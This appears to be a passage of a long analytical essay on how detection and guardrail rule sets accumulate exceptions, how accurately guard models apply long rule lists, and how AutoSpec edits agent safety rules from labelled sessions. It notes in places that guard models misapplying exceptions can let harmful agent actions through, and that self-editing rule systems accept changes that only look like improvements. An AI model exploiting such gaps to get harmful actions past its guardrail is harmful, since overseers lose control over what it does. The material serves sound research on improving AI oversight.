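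The history of one heavily edited rule suggests that this error may be small. Of the 27 exclusions the rule had ever contained, 24 were still there, and the other three had only been rewritten slightly. One rule isn't enough to be sure, but the small total of 304 withdrawals also makes it unlikely that the program missed a great many removals.

### Why a comparison of structure misses 31%

In 503 of the 1,642 cases, or 31%, the maintainer only added a value to an existing exclusion, as with the second scanner. A program that compares the structure of two versions checks how many conditions each has and how AND, OR and NOT connect them. A longer list changes neither, so the program can't detect that the rule now matches fewer events.

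An audit that counted a guardrail's rules and exceptions would have the same problem. An exception for "approved tools" could cover three tools one month and thirty the next without changing the count.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's program similarly misses edits that widen a rule by adding values to the conditions that describe what it looks for, though it does count values added to exclusions. For example, one Sigma rule detects well-known tools running under false names. When maintainers add a tool to its list, they also have to exclude that tool under its real name. If both edits only lengthen existing lists, the program records an added exclusion, although the rule now detects more than before.

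### Rules that keep changing in both directions

Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, had already studied the same Sigma history, along with 2,655 rules from the software company Splunk. About 56% of the rules in each collection had their detection logic changed at least once. Among Sigma rules at least three years old, 30% were edited more than two years after they were created, and 33% had never changed.

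Long and Evans then had GPT-5 compare consecutive versions and label the apparent purpose of each change:

| Purpose of the change | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Detect more | 41.3% | 35.9% |
| Reduce false positives | 30.2% | 18.0% |
| Both | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| Unclear | 16.5% | 34.6% |

Of the edited rules, 29.8% in Sigma and 26.2% in Splunk's collection had alternated between widening and narrowing. Long and Evans conclude that rules don't steadily approach a final form.

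Alternation is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because it requires only one widening edit and one narrowing edit. If Sigma's edits came in random order, a rule with two of them would include both kinds about half the time. Maintainers may be responding to unrelated events, such as a new attack one year and new office software the next. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers mainly checked whether GPT-5 was consistent and had correctly noticed a change, not whether it had identified the purpose.

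Some rules do show real indecision. A Splunk rule for detecting new administrator accounts switched repeatedly between a broad version that could fire on either of two events and a narrow one that required both. About 13 months after one reversal, the maintainers tried a compromise. Long and Evans point out that nobody had information from actual use about which version worked better.

Exclusions can accumulate even while rules alternate between widening and narrowing. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran conclude that "detection rules narrow over time", but their data show only that exclusions accumulate. Widening edits outnumbered narrowing ones in Long and Evans's data, so many rules probably gained both exclusions and coverage. This growth still makes rules harder to understand and may be a form of bloat.

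The two studies also seem to disagree about how quickly maintainers undo their edits. Long and Evans report a median of 114.5 hours for Sigma, but this covers only edits that somebody reversed in the next version, not exclusions that stayed.

### Why people add exclusions more often than they remove them

When a rule raises a false alarm, the person who has to deal with it usually knows what caused it. The decoy's administrator, for example, can see the scanner's address in the alert and exclude it in a minute. Analysts are under strong pressure to add such exclusions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a study of one security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% were true attacks.

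Removing the exclusion later requires more knowledge. The administrator has to find out what the address belonged to, whether the scanner still uses it, and whether anything else now relies on the exclusion. If the company has replaced the scanner and given its address to another machine, the rule skips that machine too, and the alerts that would normally lead someone to review the exclusion never appear.

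Several findings are consistent with this explanation:

- When maintainers narrowed a Sigma rule twice in succession, the edits were a median of 32 days apart, compared with 125 days for two widening edits. This suggests that they narrowed rules in response to complaints.
- Words such as "false positive" or "legitimate" appeared in the descriptions of 30.9% of the edits that added exclusions and that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could match to a single description. For edits that neither added nor withdrew an exclusion, the figure was 3.0%.
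- About three-quarters of the removals came within a year, when people were more likely to remember the reason.

Maintainers can remove conditions quickly when the harm from keeping them is visible. In December 2021, they added about 181 search terms to a Sigma rule for detecting a password-stealing tool. Two weeks later, they removed about 153 terms because of the rule's "massive performance impact". A slow rule affects everyone who runs it, but an outdated exclusion is harder to notice because it reduces alerts without noticeably slowing the rule.

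In Chakrabarti's experiment with instructions for a language model, recording the reasons greatly reduced this kind of growth. Nobody has run such an experiment on Sigma, and one example suggests that a recorded reason may not be enough. A maintainer excluded whole folders of installed software from a rule and added a comment asking users to replace the folders with the specific programs they ran. The broad exclusion was still in the public rule three and a half years later, and nobody was responsible for changing that shared version.

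Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also tested whether maintainers paid more attention to exclusions that could do more damage. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, to find rules that were Sigma's only coverage of a technique. Exclusions on these rules lasted about as long as exclusions on rules whose techniques other rules also covered, with no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.49).

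This doesn't prove that maintainers ignored the risk. Only 71 exclusions were on rules without backup, and maintainers had removed 8 of them, so the test could have missed a substantial difference. The researchers also used the 2026 collection to determine which rules had backup, and it may differ from what a maintainer faced years earlier.

### Are the lasting exclusions simply correct?

An exclusion may last because it is right. If the company keeps its scanner for ten years, the exclusion should stay that long too. The rule for tools under false names will need its exclusions for as long as the rule exists. Early removals are also consistent with this explanation, since maintainers might find the bad exclusions within a year and keep the good ones. The survival estimates can't distinguish well-chosen exclusions from forgotten ones.

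Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined how much the exclusions could weaken protection. A process without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the values that excluded files or programs by location or name, while 33.0% required privileged access. This is a reason to review the first group before the second, particularly the 12.3% of values that are also broad. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that any exclusion is wrong, because that depends on what the excluded software does in each organisation.

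Better evidence comes from another field, static analysis, where researchers could test whether old exceptions still had a purpose. Static analysers look for likely mistakes in code without running it, and developers can add comments that suppress particular warnings. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,873 suppressions in ten Python projects and found that 50.8% no longer suppressed any warning.

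The number of suppressions kept rising, as in Sigma, and developers tended to either remove each one within a few months or keep it for a long time. This similarity makes it plausible that many of Sigma's old exclusions are unnecessary too, but it doesn't establish how many, because code changes differently from the software and networks that Sigma rules monitor.

An unnecessary exception can do harm. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that later hid at least 184 new warnings, probably by accident. Six of the 59 had been useless before they began to hide new warnings.

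To settle the question for Sigma, researchers would need logs from organisations that use the rules. They could run each rule with and without an exclusion and have analysts judge the records that only the exclusion had kept quiet:

- If there are no such records over a long period, the exclusion is probably obsolete in that organisation.
- If there are many and all are harmless, the exclusion is doing its job.
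- If some are attacks, the exclusion is too broad or has become wrong.

The test would have to cover many organisations, because the same exclusion could be necessary in one and useless in another. It would also need a lot of data to find rare attacks. If one hidden record in 10,000 were an attack, analysts would have to judge about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Adding recordings of known attacks would reduce this work, but it wouldn't show how often such attacks happen.

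### Exclusions in rules for AI agents

AI agents give rule writers a new reason to add exclusions. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) reports that harmless coding agents now set off security rules written for human attackers. The company had already adjusted one rule, more than five years old, to reduce false positives from agents, and it expects to adjust others. An exclusion for everything a coding agent does would be too broad, though, because Sophos wants some rules to keep firing on behaviour that is risky whoever is responsible.

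Language models are also starting to write rules of this kind. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* describes a public format, based partly on Sigma, with more than 400 rules for detecting attacks on AI agents. According to the project's own page, a language model analyses each new attack and proposes a rule, which people then review and test for precision. Users can report missed attacks and false positives. Faster rule writing could produce more false positives to correct, but the project is too new to show whether its exclusions will last as long as Sigma's.

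The pressure to add exceptions should be at least as strong in a guardrail that blocks actions as in detection rules, because a false positive stops someone's work instead of adding an alert to a queue. A language model that handles the complaints can write an exception in seconds, but it has no more reason than a person to revisit it unless the developers give it that task and the necessary records.

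Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest giving each exclusion a review or expiry date. Automatic expiry is safer for exclusions than for refusal rules, because when an exclusion expires by mistake, the old false positive returns and somebody complains. In a blocking guardrail, the false positive also interrupts somebody's work.

Developers could avoid the interruption by recording what each exception lets through. Sophos runs some of its detection rules silently, logging matches without blocking anything. A guardrail could run the original rule, without the exception, in the same way. The exception would still permit actions, but a reviewer could see which ones and how often.

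## How accurately guard models apply long rule lists

A guard model can misjudge any of its rules, whereas security software applies a Sigma rule and its exclusions exactly, however many there are. Hu and Hooi's defence let more attacks through when one model read every stored rule at once. Several larger experiments have tested lists of up to 500 rules, but most changed other things along with the number of rules.

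### Two ways a longer list causes errors

A model may judge each rule less accurately on a longer list, because the rules distract it or affect one another. It may also judge each rule as well as before and simply have more chances to slip. As with false positives, independent errors add up: if it gets each of *n* rules right with probability *q*, it gets all of them right with probability

*qⁿ*

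*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o followed single instructions about coding style. For six of them, the rates ranged from 79.4% (a rule about variable name length) to 100%, and their product is 68%. GPT-4o could therefore break at least one of the six rules in about a third of its programs, even if it got no worse at following any of them.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 2025) came closest to varying only the number of rules. Each rule required the model to include a particular keyword, so the rules stayed equally simple as their number rose from 10 to 500. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which runs a similar test with 10 to 160 rules and several prompt formats, reports that the earlier study covered 20 models. The strongest of these held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply. If their accuracy on each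 rule had stayed constant, the chance of following every rule would have dropped fastest at the start, so this pattern suggests that the models became worse at individual rules once the list was long enough.

Including keywords differs from guarding, though, because every rule applied every time and none had exceptions elsewhere in the list. The same was true of McMillan's test of configuration files.

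### An exception that reverses a verdict

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested guards on lists with such exceptions. They used language models to write 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, with three policies for each conversation. The guard must list every rule that the chatbot broke. The policies come in three levels:

- L0 has separate rules. About half are distractors, which concern the same topic but don't apply to anything the chatbot did.
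- L1 keeps these rules and adds exceptions, which waive a rule in some circumstances, and conditional rules, which make a rule stricter.
- L2 expresses rules of all these kinds in the terms of an invented regulatory framework, so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training.

In one conversation, a start-up founder wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. The chatbot mentions a strict, fictional privacy law in its first reply. Later, the founder asks how to anonymise the recordings to avoid needing consent. The chatbot suggests distorting the voices and disguising the users' identities, but warns that this doesn't replace consent under strict laws.

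Rule 12 forbids the chatbot from offering anonymisation as a way around consent, so at L0 the chatbot has broken it. At L1, rule 19 waives rule 12 if the conversation names a strict privacy law and the user then asks about anonymisation. In that case, the chatbot must explain anonymisation methods and warn that they may not replace consent. The chatbot did both, so at L1 it has broken neither rule.

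To reach this verdict, the guard has to connect two rules seven places apart, find the two conditions in different parts of the conversation, and check for the warning. Other rules added to the same policy work differently. Rule 18 waives a rule against explaining automatic recording when children are involved, but requires the chatbot to describe how parents would consent. The chatbot didn't, so it broke rule 18 instead. Rule 7 requires any code to come with advice to consult a professional, which the chatbot gave. Conditional rule 24 also requires a warning about legal penalties when the user is in a hurry. The chatbot left this out, so it now violated rule 7. Altogether, the added rules removed three of the six original violations and created four new ones.

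Real rule sets probably have fewer interactions per case than the policies of Zhang and colleagues, who added nearly 13 exceptions and conditional rules to the average policy and required each exception to target a rule that the chatbot had broken.

### How scores fall between the levels

This table gives the share of cases in which a model, reading the whole policy, listed exactly the right rules:

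| | L0: separate rules | L1: exceptions and conditional rules added | L2: invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Average length of policy and conversation, in tokens | 1,600 | 2,800 | 4,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a guard model | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

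Zhang and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first because it did best on a more lenient score. The models' successors may do better, but the differences between levels are still informative.

Number, length and difficulty all rise together here, so the fall from L0 to L1 could have several causes. A second measure, which counts errors on individual rules, implies that GPT-5.5 misjudged roughly 3.5–4% of the rules at both levels. At that rate, the chance of judging every rule correctly falls from about 54% with 16 rules to about 34% with 29, close to the observed results. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have handled the exceptions about as well as the simple rules, and to have done worse mainly because there were more rules to judge.

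By contrast, the same calculation shows that the guard model did become worse at applying each rule. Its error rate per rule rose from 6–8% at L0 to somewhere between 11% and 24% at L1. At L2, even GPT-5.5 misjudged 6–9% of the rules. The list was only 15% longer than at L1, so the unfamiliar terms were probably the main cause.

The kinds of mistake also changed between levels. At L0, models often reacted to matching words without checking what the rule required. For example, one rule forbade the chatbot to suggest that an AI could earn co-authorship by writing a lot of the text. GPT-5.5 marked the rule as broken when the chatbot said that some people might argue this but that most guidelines rule it out. At L1, exceptions became the main source of errors for most models. Models commonly applied an exception because one phrase matched, even though its other conditions weren't met. In a guardrail,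 this could let a harmful action through.

More computation helped where the rules interacted. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from low to its highest added 5.5 points to its lenient score at L1 and 14.5 at L2, but little at L0. In a sample of 300 cases, running Claude Opus 4.7 inside the coding agent Claude Code, which let it work through a case in several steps, raised its share of perfect lists at L1 from 33.3% to 41.1%.

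A guard can block an answer without identifying every rule it breaks. If a chatbot has broken six rules and the guard finds five, the guard will still block the answer. The full list matters more to a maintainer who wants to know which rules are causing refusals. SafePyramid is also a poor test of over-refusal, because the average conversation breaks at least five rules.

### Checking one rule at a time

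Zhang and colleagues also had models judge one rule per call. Each call included the other rules that mattered for that judgement, such as its exceptions, and a program then collected the answers into a list. The table again gives the share of perfect lists:

| Model and method | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
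| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The guard model improved from 2.0% to 42.3% at L1. It could apply a rule with its exception when it saw the two together, but could rarely do this for a whole policy. GPT-5.5 also improved at L1, but did slightly worse on separate rules. Perhaps seeing similar rules side by side helps a strong model tell them apart. The scores also leave out refusals, and GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the time with the whole policy and 2.1% with single rules, so the two methods weren't scored on quite the same cases.

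Some of the benefit at L1 comes from somebody having already found the exceptions that belong to each rule. Finding them is part of what makes the whole policy hard to apply. Developers can do the same for a real rule set by storing each exception inside its rule, like the *Unless* field in AgentGuard, or attaching it to the rule, like a ripple-down exception. If a system adds every new permission as a separate sentence, the guard model has to match exceptions to rules at every check.

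Zhang and colleagues note that separate checks cost more but don't say how much. An average L1 policy needs 29 calls instead of one, and each call must include the conversation. If the conversation takes up 1,000 tokens, repeating it takes about 29,000 tokens, ten times the length of the original prompt. Reusing stored computations would again reduce the cost, but separate checks would still test every rule, unlike the matching methods developed for Soar. A developer could reserve separate checks for rules with exceptions, since GPT-5.5 gained nothing from them on simple rules.

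### AdaGuard on lists of up to 100 rules

Smaller models can handle longer lists if developers train them for it. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained guard models of three sizes to judge agents' actions, and sometimes users' requests, against policies of 1 to 100 rules. Their test has 1,000 cases, half of which break at least one rule. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, achieved these scores:

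| Cases | Correct on whether any rule was broken | Exact list of broken rules |
|---|---|---|
| 51–100 rules | 88.40% | 77.20% |
| All cases, 1–100 rules | 89.50% | 77.10% |

The second row includes the long policies, so the shorter ones together must have scored slightly above 89.5% on the first measure and slightly below 77.1% on the second. The first row therefore doesn't show that accuracy falls as policies grow. A gap of 1.1 points could also be due to chance, even if half of the test cases had long policies. Feng and colleagues report that the share of exact lists doesn't fall steadily from one length band to the next. They add that the bands contain different cases with different mixes of violations, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of how the number of rules affects accuracy.

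Some training examples add relevant rules that the agent hasn't broken, without changing the agent's actions. Adding rules to the test cases in the same way, in steps from 10 to 100, would show directly how much a longer list reduces accuracy.

The 77% is also inflated by cases that break no rules, for which the exact list is empty. A model that always gave an empty list would score 50%. AdaGuard's precision and recall imply that it flagged 16 of the 500 harmless cases and missed 89 of the 500 with violations. It must therefore have given the exact list for 287 of the 500 cases with violations, or 57%.

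GPT-5.2, which had no special training for the task, made the opposite kind of mistake, flagging 42% of the harmless cases while catching 94% of those with violations. A guardrail that blocks actions would stop a lot of legitimate work at that rate. But GPT-5.2 beat AdaGuard by 83.1% to 76.8% on DynaBench, a separate collection of conversations and rules. Much of AdaGuard's advantage on its own test may come from training on similar cases, so a developer with different rules shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

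### GUARDEN: splitting a broad rule into small checks

The wording of rules can matter as much as their number. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, present GUARDEN, a system that judges whether an image breaks a regulation. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the regulation into small yes-or-no checks joined by AND, OR and NOT. A second call reviews the result and asks for improvements.
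2. For each image, other programs locate the relevant objects, read any text and estimate distances.
3. GUARDEN answers each check from this information, and ordinary code combines the answers.

One part of New York's building code, for instance, becomes:

*violation = obstruction AND inside the exit route AND NOT a permitted projection*

The researchers tested GUARDEN on 434 generated images and 16 sections of Meta's rules for social media posts. They paired each image with each section and counted a false alarm whenever the system reported a violation of a section that the image's label didn't mention. When the vision model Gemma 4 26B read a whole section and gave a verdict, it raised false alarms for 12.1% of these pairs. GUARDEN, using the same model, reduced this to 2.0%. For the section on dangerous organisations, the rate fell from 52.8% to 7.8%. The rate rose only for the section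 on violent and graphic content, from 2.8% to 8.2%.

Adding separate refusal rules increases false positives, as calculated earlier, but splitting one rule into conditions that must all hold reduces them. Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" to each of three checks 20% of the time, independently. If any "yes" is enough to block, as with separate refusal rules, the false positive rate is 49%. If all three must be "yes", it is 0.8%.

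GUARDEN also caught more violations, even though requiring several conditions could cause more misses. On the main test for Meta's rules, the share it caught rose from 16.5% to 70.0%.

GUARDEN changes two things at once, since it splits the rules and also uses extra programs to inspect the image. One ablation helps to separate them. It keeps the split rules but has the vision model answer each check directly from the image. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations caught:

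| Area | Whole rule | Split rule, image only | Full GUARDEN | GUARDEN without review of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | 45.4 | 75.9 | 84.4 | 74.6 |
| Construction safety | 78.6 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 62.2 |
| Social media posts | 26.6 | 64.7 | 69.0 | 46.3 |
| Advertising | 57.1 | 53.4 | 74.9 | 45.1 |

Splitting rules accounts for most of the improvement in food safety and social media posts, but for little or none in construction and advertising. A poor split can also do harm. Without the review step, GUARDEN did worse in construction and advertising than the model that read the whole rule, although those results varied a lot between runs.

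The 12.1% false-alarm rate may be too high. Each image was made to break one section, but it may also break others that its label doesn't mention. An image with a hate symbol, for example, could reasonably count as both hateful conduct and dangerous organisations. Some of the "false" alarms may therefore have been correct, and GUARDEN may have reduced them partly by missing real violations. The images also show only 46 different scenes, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

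Kim, Kwack and colleagues examined faulty splits of the advertising rules and found that 86% of the errors were checks with vague words such as "large" or "many", which splitting a rule doesn't make clearer. Missing conditions were less common but could be very damaging. GUARDEN scored 1.3 on a rule about undisclosed advertising because the split had left out one condition, and 100 after the researchers restored it. The fault was easy to repair because the conditions were written out separately.

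GUARDEN takes 9 to 12 seconds per image and uses roughly 9,000 to 16,000 tokens. It runs many checks at the same time, so adding checks increases computation more than delay. Checking text would not require image analysis, but an agent that waited ten seconds before each of 20 actions would still take over three minutes longer. A developer might therefore split only the rules that cause the most false positives.

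## AutoSpec: editing logical rules from labelled examples

AutoSpec keeps its rules in logic, which ordinary code can apply exactly, so it avoids the errors guard models make when reading rules. Experts write the first rules, users label the agent's sessions as safe or unsafe, and AutoSpec edits the rules to fit the labels. Unlike Hu and Hooi's defence, it learns from false alarms as well as missed harm. Ma and colleagues built it to keep rules from becoming outdated, but rules that a program repeatedly edits to fit recorded cases can also get worse at judging new ones.

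### Predicates and four kinds of edit

A predicate is a yes-or-no test of one event in a session, such as whether a command destroys files or whether a robot is near a hot stove. Each predicate is a small program, and AutoSpec had 16 to 24 of them for each kind of agent. It writes its rules in AgentSpec, a language introduced in *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025). An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers the check, the predicates that must hold, and a response, such as asking the user to confirm the action. AutoSpec changes only the predicates, in four ways:

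| Edit | Effect on a rule with condition A | Error it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | A becomes A AND B | False positive |
| Add an exception | A becomes A AND NOT B | False positive |
| Add a branch | A new rule B joins the set, so either A or B is enough | Missed harm |
| Relax | A AND B becomes A | Missed harm |

Ma and colleagues show how such edits produce the file-deletion rule quoted earlier. It starts as

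*destructive command*

and wrongly flags the deletion of temporary files, so AutoSpec adds an exception:

*destructive command AND NOT temporary file*

This still misses harmful deletions that use *shutil.rmtree*, a Python function that deletes a folder and everything in it. AutoSpec adds a branch:

*(destructive command AND NOT temporary file) OR uses shutil.rmtree*

The exception applies only to the first branch, so the final version has a new fault:

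| Action | First version | With the exception | With the new branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a project file with an ordinary command | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Delete a temporary file with an ordinary command | Flagged | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete a project folder with *shutil.rmtree* | Allowed | Allowed | Flagged |
| Delete a temporary folder with *shutil.rmtree* | Allowed | Allowed | Flagged |

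If a user reports the last case, AutoSpec can add the same exception to the second branch. The rule set then contains the exception twice, much as a ripple-down tree can repeat a condition. If the labelled sessions include no such case, the false positive remains.

None of the four edits deletes a whole rule, so the number of rules can fall only if an edit makes two of them identical. AutoSpec can remove an exception, which Sigma's maintainers rarely did, by relaxing a rule. But nothing prompts it to do so unless the exception has let through a session that somebody labelled unsafe.

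### Finding the predicates that separate the errors

With about 20 predicates and four operators, there are too many combinations of edits to try them all. AutoSpec narrows the search in each round:

1. It runs the current rules on every labelled session and collects the missed harms and the false alarms.
2. It passes these errors to a solver for inductive logic programming (ILP), a method that derives logical rules from examples. The solver looks for the smallest combination of predicates that holds for every missed harm and for no false alarm.
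3. It turns those predicates into candidate edits. Some candidates are chains that widen the rules in one place and narrow them in another.
4. It scores each edited rule set on all the labelled sessions and keeps the best one if it beats the current set. Otherwise it stops.

The chains matter because correcting one error often causes another. When Ma and colleagues allowed only single edits, F1 reached 0.72 after ten rounds, compared with 0.98 after four rounds with chains. The full search for the code agent took 20 seconds on a laptop, so a team could easily repeat it.

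AutoSpec's rules test one event at a time, which causes a problem in one of the paper's own examples. A script steals credentials by reading them at one step and contacting an outside server at another. The solver proposes the combination "reads credentials AND contacts an external host", but neither step satisfies both predicates, so the new rule would never fire on this script. Ma and colleagues point out that a predicate can take earlier events into account, though somebody has to write that predicate first because AutoSpec can't create one.

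The solver also depends on accurate labels. If a user marks a harmless session as unsafe, the solver may find no combination that fits all the examples, or only a contrived one. LiSA, by Kim and colleagues, allows for some wrong reports, but it works with plain-language rules.

### A score that hardly counts size

AutoSpec selects the rule set with the higher F1 and breaks exact ties by higher precision, then fewer unresolved errors, then fewer rules. A set of 60 rules would therefore beat a set of six if its F1 were 0.001 higher.

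F1 can be written as

*F1 = 2c / (2c + f + m)*

where *c* is the number of harmful sessions caught, *f* the number of false positives and *m* the number of harmful sessions missed. A new branch that catches one more harmful session without flagging a harmless one always raises F1. In principle, every missed session could get a rule of its own.

AutoSpec limits this growth by stopping when it reaches a target score (0.95 in the code test) or after a set number of rounds. But it is meant for continuous use, and each new batch of labels would restart the process. It also gives lower priority to predicates that its rules already use, to avoid proposing the same edit repeatedly. This probably does more to encourage variety than to keep the rule set small.

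Ma and colleagues list the number of rules and predicates among their measures but don't report final counts, so their experiments can't show whether the rule sets became bloated.

### Results for a code agent and a household robot

The code data set has 191 sessions of agents running Python. The 91 harmful sessions come from a public benchmark that covers 25 kinds of risk. A language model wrote the other 100 and was told to make them resemble the harmful ones without triggering the security predicates. Predicates should therefore separate these two groups more easily than they would separate harmful sessions from real work. The other data set has 100 sessions of a robot in a simulated home, 52 of them unsafe, for example because the robot carries liquid near electronics.

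Ma and colleagues report these results as held-out, meaning that they come from sessions not used for editing:

| Agent and rules | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0.698 |
| Code, edited without ILP | 0 | 26 | 0.480 |
| Code, AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Robot, expert rules | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Robot, edited without ILP | 0 | 26 | 0.667 |
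| Robot, AutoSpec | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

The experts' code rules were too broad and their robot rules were too narrow, and AutoSpec largely corrected both. This is an advantage over systems that can only add refusals, which could have improved the robot rules but not the code rules.

However, the exact figures are doubtful. The robot results imply a test set containing all 52 unsafe sessions in the data, so these sessions can't all have been held out. AutoSpec's two F1 scores are also identical to its scores on the sessions it used for editing. In the code results, the expert rules' errors imply 38 harmful test sessions, while AutoSpec's precision implies 48. The two false positive counts, 31 and 2, may therefore come from test sets of different sizes.

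A second experiment is a safer guide. Ma and colleagues edited the rules on a random 70% of the sessions and tested them on the other 30%:

| Agent | F1 on the sessions used for editing | F1 on the others | Precision on the others | Recall on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.973 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Robot | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

The code rules performed well, but the robot result is less reassuring than its F1 suggests. The 30 test sessions were most likely 18 unsafe and 12 harmless, and AutoSpec probably flagged 4 of the harmless ones. A false positive rate of a third would be serious for a household robot, though the sample is tiny. In the first experiment, a language model that judged sessions after seeing ten labelled examples scored 0.881, so AutoSpec may have had no advantage in accuracy there.

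Ten practitioners rated how easily they could modify each approach on a scale of 1 to 5, and gave AutoSpec's rules 4.83 and the language model's verdicts 2.73. But they judged four sessions and the accompanying explanations, which is much easier than maintaining several hundred rules.

About half of the sessions in both data sets are harmful, and this proportion also affects which rules look best. The robot rules from the first experiment caught 94% of harmful sessions and flagged 8% of harmless ones. If only 1% of sessions were harmful, about nine in ten of their flags would be false, and their F1 would drop from 0.933 to about 0.18. The expert rules would keep their score of 0.493 if they never misfired, and would then rank higher under AutoSpec's own criterion. A team that collects labels mainly from incidents would have the same problem, because harmful cases would be far more common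 in its examples than in normal use.

### Better on recorded cases, worse on new ones

The version of AutoSpec without ILP chose predicates by counting how many cases each one covered, and it accepted an edit only if it raised the score on the tuning sessions. Yet on the held-out code sessions, its rules scored 0.480, below the 0.698 of the expert rules it was supposed to improve. The edits removed all 31 false positives but left 26 of 38 harmful sessions undetected.

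Ma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the rules fitted peculiarities of the tuning sessions instead of the difference between safe and harmful behaviour. They may be right, but their figures don't establish it. They report the same precision and recall for this version on the tuning and held-out sessions, whereas an overfitted rule set should do better on the sessions it was tuned on. Equal scores are also hard to reconcile with the acceptance test, unless the expert rules had scored below 0.480 on the tuning sessions.

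The acceptance test guarantees that the score on the recorded sessions never falls, but an edit can raise that score by luck. Suppose an edit changes the verdict on five recorded sessions and is as likely to be wrong as right on each. It has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. AutoSpec scored 319 candidates for the code agent. If all of them had been like this, about ten would still have got all five right.

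Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, give three reasons why a system that repeatedly edits itself accepts bad changes. Choosing the best of many candidates favours lucky ones. The chance that at least one test goes wrong increases with each round. Later edits respond to earlier results on the same examples, so those examples no longer give an independent test. Using fresh examples in every round would remove only the third problem.

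Several recent experiments show how common this is, although they concern prompts, agent software and a data-classification program rather than safety rules:

- Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested the usual practice of accepting any change that raises the score. On average, about 46% of the accepted changes brought no true improvement.
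- In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the figure was as high as 20.7%, depending on the system.
- *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 edited prompts. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for editing and 5.2 points on new ones. Of 12 prompts that improved on the first set, three got worse on the second.
- In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final test score was below the best score seen during editing in 115 of 162 runs.

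Edits usually help less than the editing score suggests, and a substantial minority do harm. A safety rule set that accepts many edits would accumulate some harmful ones, while the score its maintainers watch would keep rising.

Stricter acceptance tests can prevent most of this. Gao and colleagues require stronger statistical evidence before accepting a change, which cut the share of bad changes to 2.8%. Sun and colleagues also tell the program that proposes edits only whether a change passed, not which examples it got wrong. No false improvements got through, and final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. AutoSpec needs the details of each error to find a repair, so it would need one set of examples to learn from and another to decide which edits to accept.

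### The fixed list of predicates

AutoSpec's short list of predicates gives it some protection against overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) builds on the classical argument that short descriptions generalise because there are only a few of them, so it is unlikely that one will fit the examples by accident. With *M* possible rules and *n* independent examples, there is a 95% chance that every rule's error rate on the examples is within

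*√(ln(40M) / 2n)*

of its true error rate. Twenty predicates allow 1,350 combinations of one, two or three. With 134 examples, about as many as in the 70% of the code sessions, the margin is 20 percentage points for a single combination. For a set of five such combinations, it is 36 points.

These are worst-case margins, and the gaps that Ma and colleagues measured were much smaller. But the calculation suggests that size matters for more than speed and upkeep, because each extra branch makes a good score on the same examples weaker evidence that the rules will work on new ones. Subtracting a small penalty from the score for each rule would account for this, while using size only as the last tie-breaker almost never does. The penalty would have to depend on the harm a rule prevents, or it would remove rules against rare disasters.

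The fixed list of predicates also limits what AutoSpec can repair. If an agent gets a new tool, there may be no predicate for what the tool does. A predicate can also go out of date. Suppose a rule makes an exception for temporary files, defined as any file in one folder, and the developers start using that folder for customers' documents. AutoSpec can drop the exception or add conditions to it, but it can't correct the definition. Ma and colleagues suggest using the errors that remain at the end of a run to identify missing predicates, which a person would then write.

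The experiments also did not test the drift that AutoSpec is meant to correct. The 30% of sessions called "incoming" tasks in the second experiment were chosen at random from the same data, so the agent, its tools and the kinds of risk were the same. The benchmark has up to four harmful sessions for each kind of risk, so a random split will often put some on each side. Gaines and Compton's test on thyroid cases sorted by date was much harder.

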